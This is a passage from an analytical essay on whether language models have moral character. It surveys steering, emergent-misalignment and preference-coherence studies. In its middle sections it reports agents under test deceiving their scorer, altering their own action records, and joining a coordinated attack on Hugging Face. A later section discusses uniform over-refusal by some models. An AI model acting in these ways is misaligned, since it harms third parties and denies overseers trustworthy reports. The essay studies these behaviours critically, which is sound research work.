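Each model produced 3,000 such curves. Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of the curves passed, ranging from 10 percent for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through the first stage of training to 80 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps directly, they chose the better one 97 percent of the time, so misunderstanding the ladders does not fully explain the failures. A model may therefore prefer step 4 to some statement B, B to step 5, and step 5 to step 4, which no utility function can represent.

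A single dip makes a whole curve fail, so an average of 59.5 percent is better than it sounds. If each of the six transitions in a curve had an independent 8 percent chance of going the wrong way, only about 60 percent of curves would pass. For about 95 percent of the ladders, the position of a step also helped to predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had held back from the analysis. They reasonably conclude that the models respond to improvements but don't have a fully ordered set of values.

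A flat curve passes the test but provides little evidence that a model's values are coherent. A model that prefers B to all seven steps produces one. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning, its win rates showed a significant trend in only 58 percent of its comparisons. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed one in 86 percent, though only 25 percent of its curves passed. Opus may have scored well partly because the improvements often didn't affect its choice. That may be sensible, since a slightly better pension need not outweigh a war.

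The next table shows the percentage of curves that passed when the same model answered with and without reasoning first.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made five of the six models more coherent and GLM-4.5 less coherent. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was less coherent than Mini with or without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with size. Ajayi and colleagues found that the models were least coherent on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. This explanation is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

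These are also only stated preferences, since the model is answering a prompt about which state of the world it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences. Like questionnaire answers, they may not match what a model does.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's situation shows how it responds, but not what inside it produces the response. Retraining comes closer to showing that. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on a limited set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the resulting models also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

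Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so further training alone does not explain the result. Neither did models trained on insecure code that the request had framed as educational, so writing flawed code does not explain it either. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its author. Someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing it for a computer security class does not suggest this.

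Research on Honesty-Humility has no experiment comparable to that of Betley and his co-authors, who changed one narrow habit in language models and found that many others changed with it. The models' dispositions are therefore not unrelated local traits. A single underlying attribute would explain this, but so would a network of habits that affect one another, as when a man who stops padding his expenses also becomes more truthful at home.

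*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect occurs across model families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning adds only a rank-1 adapter, a tiny set of weights that can push the model's activity in only one direction. This supports the idea of a shared cause, since such a small change can affect many kinds of conduct. However, the conduct depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. This difference suggests that training does more than move models along one scale from good to bad.

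Researchers disagree about why narrow training has broad effects. *Follow the Gradient* describes work in which models fine-tuned on different data converged on a similar internal representation of general misalignment, apparently because a broad change is more stable than one limited to the task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. If so, the model should become more like it was before safety training, and need not have acquired a new malicious character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different combination of models, data and methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against each other.

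None of the explanations would show that the original model's good conduct had a single cause. A head injury can make a polite and honest man rude and dishonest, but it doesn't follow that his politeness and honesty had the same cause.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and others at Anthropic and elsewhere identified directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. They called these directions persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as a way to control and monitor a model's character.

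Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied the method to altruism in one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. They described altruism in a sentence and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers.
2. Qwen answered each dilemma with five different instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 mini rated as clearly different in altruism.
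3. They averaged the activations over each answer, then subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones. The difference is the altruism vector, x.
4. While Qwen played economic games, they added a multiple of this vector to its activations a at layer 20 of 28, so that they became a + βx. A positive β steers the model towards altruism and a negative β steers it away.

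If each word had only two activations, the altruistic answers might average (3, 1) and the selfish ones (1, 2), which gives the vector (2, −1). With β = 0.5, activations of (2, 2) would become (3, 1.5). Real models have thousands of activations per word, but the arithmetic is the same.

In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and $55 when steered with β = 3. When steered, it also talked more about kindness and less about utility in justifying its choices. This independently replicates the basic finding that adding such a vector can change behaviour, using a different trait and measuring choices as well as ratings of text.

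However, steering sometimes changed what the model said much more than what it did. In a game where the player had earlier cost the other player $100, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings of Qwen's answers but raised its payments by only half. Sun and Zhang also made a vector for forgiveness. In a game with a partner who had betrayed the model's trust, steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money because it now recommended rebuilding trust cautiously. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the model had become more forgiving.

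In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried the method on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering had its largest effects on traits that the models do not normally show, such as exaggeration, sycophancy and inventing facts. It added little to traits that they already showed, including being ethical and the eight other traits related to carrying out tasks. For some traits the usual procedure failed. To measure malice, for instance, they asked questions such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. But gpt-oss-20b refused to write malicious answers when told to be evil, so they had no examples from which to calculate a vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did work.

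They also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits interfered so much that the model showed both traits less strongly than when it was steered towards each alone. So the vectors do not act independently of each other.

### Whether the vector explains what a model normally does

Steering is a real intervention, and in one respect it is better than most manipulations of people, because the researcher knows exactly which numbers she changed. But she doesn't necessarily know what those numbers represent. The altruism vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of answers, and the altruistic answers may also have been warmer in tone, more moralising or more obedient to an instruction to sound kind. These other differences could explain why steering sometimes affects the model's words more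 than its choices.

Manipulations of people often change several things at once, and steering can too. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with the increase in carelessness 18 percent as large as the increase in nervousness. It describes this side effect as small and predictable. Researchers can measure side effects precisely in a model, but only the ones they look for. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, strong steering also produced grandiose language, mismatches between the model's reasoning and its choices, and occasional switches from English to Chinese. At that strength, the vector may be changing choices by disrupting the model rather than by making it altruistic.

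Even a perfectly clean vector might not explain a model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model tells the truth in 90 of 100 tests, and adding an honesty vector raises this to 99. This shows that the vector can produce honesty, but not that it produced the original 90 honest answers. To test that, researchers must remove the vector's direction from the model's activations. If the model then tells the truth only 20 times, at least 70 of the 90 honest answers depended on that direction. If it still tells the truth 88 times, the direction may account for very few of them.

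Steering away from a trait works less well than steering towards it. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, moderate negative steering made Qwen only slightly more selfish, and stronger negative steering made it offer more money in two games. Perhaps selfishness is a separate direction and not the opposite of altruism. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so their results don't show what happens when a trait the model normally shows is removed. The claim that someone would have kept the wallet if she had been less honest is about removing a trait, which is where the evidence from steering models is weakest.

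Zeng and colleagues also mention a 2026 proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not identifiable, which in general means that the available data fit more than one answer equally well. Two researchers might therefore find different vectors for honesty and be unable to tell from the data which one the model uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats such vectors as useful but describes them as a summary of the model's representations, not a complete account of the mechanism.

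### Tests that a model recognises

All these experiments use test prompts, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. An instruction to answer a moral dilemma with a single letter does not look like an ordinary request. Hartshorne and May could disguise their tests of pupils as normal schoolwork, but a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the test it is taking.

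The resulting error can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognise. The researcher will observe cheating in 2 percent of tests. If the model never mistakes ordinary work for a test, it will cheat in 10 percent of its ordinary work, five times the observed rate. Running more of the same tests would make the 2 percent estimate more precise without correcting the error.

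Language models that recognise they are being tested do not always behave better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and work on their own, on a benchmark of computer-security tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible. Some agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that knew they were being tested, had consulted the paper about the benchmark, and reasoned at length about how the automated scorer worked. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer.

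A model might behave worse in a test like this than it would in a job without a scorer, or it might be willing to break rules whenever a task seems impossible. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could keep the task the same and vary the signs that it is a test, much as Fultz and Batson varied whether anyone would learn of a refusal to help Janet. She would also have to check what the model infers from those signs. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but METR believes that OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

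### Why the agents attacked

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers to their tasks. Its investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They used an AI model to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of these agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts.

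Those two counts give little reason to prefer one motive over the other, because at least 86 agents must have shown both interests. The AI model also classified each agent's main motive as interest in the scorer for about 60 percent of agents, and as interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to separate and that its staff did not check the classifications in detail.

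The agents' situation is better evidence. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and had found a way to produce the required answers, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. Information about the scorer, however, might have helped them make an illegitimate answer look legitimate. Like Batson's method, this reasoning depends on which action would serve which motive, though here nobody had arranged the situation to separate the motives.

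The written reasoning is a kind of self-report that the agent produced while acting, not on a questionnaire afterwards. It is useful evidence, but an agent's stated reason may not be what caused it to join. METR adds that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and vaguely hoped to find something interesting. In the sample of 100, the model also classified 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help the others.

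The sample also contains only agents that joined. If the agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain why the others joined. METR describes one agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been communicating for some time quickly joined, so there were few agents to compare them with.

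METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records they had, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

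An experiment could have answered some of these questions. Researchers could have randomly assigned possible or impossible tasks to copies of the same model, or truthfully told some copies how the scorer worked, and then recorded which copies joined a simulated attack. But about 95 percent of the agents involved came from an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and METR could not run it.

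## Whether a language model can have a moral character

People describe language models as honest, kind or sneaky, and some developers deliberately train them to have a good character. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer its customers, and the model tells a woman that the shop overcharged her, which she hadn't noticed. Someone who calls the model honest might be claiming any of four things:

- Its outputs are regular. In the conversations that somebody has checked, it told overcharged customers the truth. Counting is enough to establish this.
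- It has a stable disposition. It would also tell the truth in conditions that nobody has checked, for instance if the refund were very large. To establish this, researchers have to vary the conditions.
- The disposition responds to moral reasons. The model tells her because the money is hers, and would act differently if it weren't. Researchers have to change the facts that matter morally, and separately the facts that don't, and see which changes affect what the model does.
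- The model is a moral agent. It deserves praise for telling her and would have deserved blame for keeping quiet. Behaviour can't establish this without a theory of what makes anyone responsible.

Each claim can be true even if the ones below it are false. Much of the dispute is about how many of the claims, starting from the top, must be true before a model can literally be called "honest".

A virtue questionnaire can show which answers a language model tends to choose, but this does not establish that the model has the virtues the questionnaire names. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine families of models on five virtues, based on their answers to written dilemmas. The models averaged 90 out of 100 for practical wisdom and 77 for temperance, and their answers were about 90 percent consistent. But Aristotle thought that practical wisdom brings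 all the other virtues with it, so on his account no agent should be very wise and only moderately temperate.

### Character as a stable disposition

The least demanding definition of character comes from people who want to predict what AI systems will do. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines it as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. A system that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character on this definition, even if it feels and understands nothing. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues) takes a similar, behaviourist view, on which traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy may appear as consistent patterns of behaviour.

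This definition suits the cases that worry MacAskill and Davidson, such as a general who tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal to him alone. If the system reliably refuses, it hardly matters to the rest of the country whether it feels anything. But regularities in its outputs aren't enough to show that it reliably refuses. If such an order comes up once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing none. Researchers therefore have to stage the situation, and the model may then detect the test.

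Like Doris's local traits, a disposition described only by the behaviour it produces explains little. One model might refuse to help a general because he used the word "coup", and another because he is trying to seize power. The two will behave identically until a general asks for help seizing power without using the word. So even someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour needs to know what the model is responding to.

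### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and others, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

Most tests of language models' ethical competence measure only performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that report such tests. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Only 33 asked the models to justify their verdicts, and only 23 tested how well the models identified or weighed the morally relevant features of a case. Almost all the papers used scenarios whose writers had already picked out those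 features.

A model can score well on moral verdicts even if they don't depend on any relevant facts. Suppose a test describes 100 lies, of which 90 are wrong and 10 are acceptable. A model that classifies every lie as wrong will score 90 percent. A researcher can detect this by taking a wrongful lie to a husband and changing one fact. The verdict should change if the lie now protects his surprise party, but not if it is now told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Because the model gives the same verdict every time, it will fail tests like the first and pass tests like the second.

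The examples of the party and the days of the week come from UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, one of the roadmap's authors. A model has probably read that lies about surprise parties are fine, so it could pass by repeating that. May and his co-authors call this the facsimile problem. They therefore want questions that no model has seen, including some designed to catch a model that guesses what the questioner wants to hear. They also want researchers to ask each question in several formats, because some models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question.

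Asking a model for its reasons gives only limited evidence of what caused its decision. The MoReBench test scores models' written analyses of 1,000 dilemmas using criteria written by philosophers. But a model could write an excellent analysis that played no part in its decision, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have given reasons that did not cause them to join. Changing the facts of a dilemma gives better evidence because it is an intervention. If changing only the party changes the verdict, the verdict depends on the party.

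### Knowing what is right and doing it

May does not think that current systems have moral competence. The philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic, at least about part of it. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he distinguishes analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). He gives three requirements for moral character, none of which is having feelings: enough understanding to know right from wrong, enough coherence between understanding and conduct to act on that knowledge, and a moral outlook coherent enough that both will hold in situations unlike the training data.

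Lazar is increasingly confident that models can reason well about single cases, but the evidence on how well they notice what matters has changed quickly. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on ethical scenarios. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the important ones. In a newer experiment with 1,000 generated cases, Lazar and colleagues found that models identified much the same features with and without irrelevant details. They also tried the distractors that Shaw and colleagues had used.

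The newer result is encouraging, but it compares a model's list of features with the same model's list for the uncluttered case, so a model that omits the same fact from both lists would look perfectly reliable. The experimenters also told the models to identify morally relevant features, whereas the shop's model would have to detect an overcharge while answering a question about delivery.

Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali ran another study that bears more directly on whether conduct responds to reasons. They asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, and included control cases in which the model should refuse. Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok, xAI's model, mostly helped, even with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the cases.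 The GPT models and Grok therefore seem to have had quite stable dispositions, but these hardly depended on whether the rule deserved to be obeyed.

Lazar acknowledges that most of his work so far concerns analytical competence. Someone may know what she ought to do and not do it, as the studies of ethics professors suggest. The models' incoherent preferences between outcomes also count against their meeting the third requirement, though these are only stated preferences.

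### Feeling, choice and practical wisdom

Aristotelians think that even acting reliably for good reasons may not be enough for virtue. Suppose two shop assistants each tell a customer that she was overcharged. One is tempted to keep quiet but resists, while the other feels no temptation. For Aristotle, only the second has the virtue. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) summarises a related argument by the philosophers Constantinescu and Crisp, who think that virtue requires the right feelings, choice and practical wisdom. They conclude that a robot run by AI cannot really be virtuous, because it has none of these.

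The objection about feeling is stronger for kindness than for honesty. Someone without the concern for others that Batson studied could be helpful but hardly kind. But an accountant who has no particular feelings about her clients may still be honest with them.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, focus on practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. They grant, for the sake of argument, that training could make a machine behave like someone with good habits, which they call "nice teenager level morality". Nice teenagers want to do the right thing but go wrong when values conflict. In their example, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets a chance to see a band he has wanted to see all his life. A teenager might insist that promises must always be kept, while a wise adult can judge whether the man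 may break this one.

Some argue that training cannot give a language model the ability to choose between conflicting values. A model trained on examples of honesty and examples of kindness will still need a way to choose between a hurtful truth and a comforting lie. Engineers could add a third set of examples to govern that choice, but then the model might need a way to decide when those examples apply, and so on.

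This would be a serious problem for a system that stored its principles separately and had to look up which one to use. A language model has a single set of weights, which training can adjust using cases where principles conflict. Groff and Symons's main example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022 that followed 19 rules and could not settle conflicts between them. Newer models do weigh honesty against kindness, and Lazar thinks they probably reason about moral problems better than the median human. If a particular model does this badly, that doesn't show that machines in general do.

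Groff and Symons also have a deeper argument, which would still apply if models improved. They hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise cannot be reduced to regular sequences, however complicated or probabilistic, and that a trained system can only produce such sequences. If they are right, a model could do what a wise person would do in every case and still not be wise. But then good conduct couldn't show that a person was wise either, and we would need some other reason to believe that human judgement, which also develops through experience, cannot be reduced to regular sequences. Groff and Symons accept that their argument would settle little for a Kantian or a utilitarian.

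Some philosophers give qualified answers. *Virtue and artificial moral intelligence* constructs a scale of how well suited an AI system is to judging virtue and vice, based on the stages through which people acquire virtue. Noller (2026) writes about constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with a written set of principles and that Anthropic has used for Claude. According to Zare, Noller treats artificial moral character as a useful way to think about how human commitments become stable in such a system, and locates virtue in the wider network around it. On this view, the honesty of the shop's model would belong largely to the people who wrote and enforced the principles.

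### Conditions for an artificial character

Zare agrees that current models have no character but thinks that a machine could have one. Some of the ingredients may already exist. Zare cites research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which changing the model's internal representations of emotions changed how often it resorted to blackmail, sycophancy or cheating on its tasks. These "functional emotions" do not show that the model feels anything. A model also represents fear when it writes about a frightened character in a story, and it could have learned from human writing how fear and shame are related without having either.

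For character, Zare requires three further things:

- Stakes of its own. Something must affect the system's continued operation, as a low battery affects a robot. A sentence saying that the battery is low is not enough, because the model can ignore it and a later sentence can contradict it.
- A continuing history. What the system has done must change how it evaluates later situations. Retrieving a record of an old conversation doesn't count if this only adds text to the prompt.
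- An integrated self-model. The system must keep track of its own abilities, history and commitments, and its values must persist when nobody is rewarding them or repeating them.

Zare concedes that these conditions have been argued, but not shown, to be necessary. It is plausible that courage requires stakes, since it requires having something to lose, but much less plausible that honesty does. We often trust a witness more because she has no stake in the matter.

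The second condition also seems too strict. A woman whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories may still be honest because her earlier life made her so. A model likewise has a past in its training, which Zare accepts changes its dispositions substantially. Zare replies that it matters what the training rewarded. If it rewarded the model for winning evaluators' approval, the model may have learned to please people, and its honesty may disappear when a lie would please them more.

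Zare's evidence against persistent values is that the values models express become less stable as conversations get longer, and that researchers can steer traits with persona vectors. Zare concludes that a persona is a "controllable parameter" and not a commitment. The evidence from steering is weak, because brain stimulation also made people lie less, and that doesn't show that they had no honest dispositions of their own. A better argument is that one sentence in a model's instructions can change its conduct a great deal, although Milgram found that people also do things on instruction that they would never do otherwise.

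Zare proposes a more demanding experiment than ordinary steering. Researchers would push a model's internal activity away from honesty for some time, then stop and see whether the model became honest again in situations that did not repeat the original instructions. Most systems drift back when the pushing stops, so the researchers would also need a control model that was equally honest in ordinary tests but only because a prompt told it to be. If both recovered equally well, the experiment would not distinguish a lasting disposition from an instruction. Recovery would be evidence of stability but not of virtue, because a deceptive model might return to deceiving people just as reliably.

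### What the character would belong to

It is usually clear whose character we mean when we talk about a person, but it is less clear with a language model. A developer can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, and each can begin with a different system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually doesn't see. Suppose a bank and a seller of extended warranties use the same model. The bank uses its prompt to instruct the model to help customers understand their accounts, and the model is truthful in 98 percent of conversations. The warranty seller instructs it to hide the fact that the law already covers most faults, and it is truthful in 5 percent.

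If character belongs to the weights, the prompt is part of the situation, and the model has the same character in both places. It tells the truth or deceives people depending on its instructions. We would not call a saleswoman honest if she lied whenever her manager told her to, and we should not call this model honest either. Its average truthfulness doesn't measure its character. If nine tenths of its conversations are at the bank, the model is truthful in about 89 percent overall, but that figure would fall if the bank cancelled its contract, even though the model hadn't changed. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes character training as an attempt to put traits into the weights so that every conversation has the same stable persona underneath it, and by that standard this model's training has failed.

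The moral character might instead belong to the persona, the assistant that the model has learned to play. Lazar describes a theory that a model begins as a mixture of billions of possible personas and that later training makes one of them dominant. The bank's honest assistant and the warranty seller's deceptive one would then be two personas that share a set of weights. The honest assistant would be no more responsible for the deceptive one's lies than an actor is for the lies of a character he once played.

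This answer can make the assistant's honesty impossible to disprove, because we could attribute every lie to some other persona. To avoid this, we would need to identify the persona without relying on its honesty, perhaps from the model's internal activity. We would also learn less from the assistant's good record, since a new prompt might bring out a different persona. Lazar suspects that even without such a prompt, the trained persona gives way to the original mixture on subjects far from its training, but he has not yet tested this.

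If a language model's character belongs to a single conversation, each customer of a bank that uses the model meets a different honest assistant, which exists only until the conversation ends. A customer who complained the next day would be blaming something that no longer existed. A disposition can be brief, as a glass is fragile even if someone melts it down an hour later, but we normally expect a character to last longer. Honesty in one conversation would give us reason to expect honesty in the next only because the two share weights and a prompt, and then the weights and prompt explain the honesty.

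MacAskill and Davidson attribute character to the whole deployed system, which includes the prompt, any output filters, and sometimes several AIs that work together as one. On this view, the bank's system is honest and the warranty seller's is dishonest, and rewriting the prompt changes the system's character rather than its situation.

A customer deals with the whole system, including the prompt, so an answer about the whole system is the most useful to her. A company that is choosing a model and will write its own prompt needs to know about the weights. Situationists and their critics could usually take for granted where the person ended and the situation began. With a language model, someone has to decide where the model ends and its situation begins before anyone can test whether the model is honest.

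### Praise, blame and what people ascribe

The warranty seller's customers can blame the people who wrote the prompt and trained the model, whichever answer is right. Snoswell and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that models are culpable. When they write about what a model ought to do, they mean that a failure could justify guilt or blame on the part of the user or developer. *Governing AI through character* points out that Anthropic often makes judgements before the model does, when it chooses principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. A model might still share responsibility with its developers. But anyone arguing for that would have to explain why a system should answer for conduct that others trained into it and can train out again, and a record of honest behaviour does not explain this.

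Ordinary people may be more willing to judge the character of machines. In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of a human or an AI behaving virtuously or viciously in scenarios about truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour, and asked how virtuous or vicious the agent was. Participants judged the AIs less strongly than the humans, and gave varied and more complex explanations for their judgements. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so people who now talk to language models every day might answer differently.

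Neither the participants' willingness to ascribe character to machines nor their greater reluctance to do so is evidence of whether machines have it. They judged written scenarios, so their answers could depend only on the descriptions and on what they already believed about AI. They would have answered the same way whether every machine had stable moral dispositions or none did, so by Borsboom's definition their judgements are not a valid test of whether machines have character.

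People who had used a particular model for months would know more, but a warm and fluent style might mislead them, just as a good liar's friends may think he is honest. Gamez and colleagues also discuss relational views, which hold that whether something belongs to the moral community depends on how we relate to it. Virtuous machines would then belong, though perhaps in a weaker way than people do. This may affect how we ought to treat the shop's model, but it doesn't help the customer know whether the model will tell her if the shop overcharges her again.
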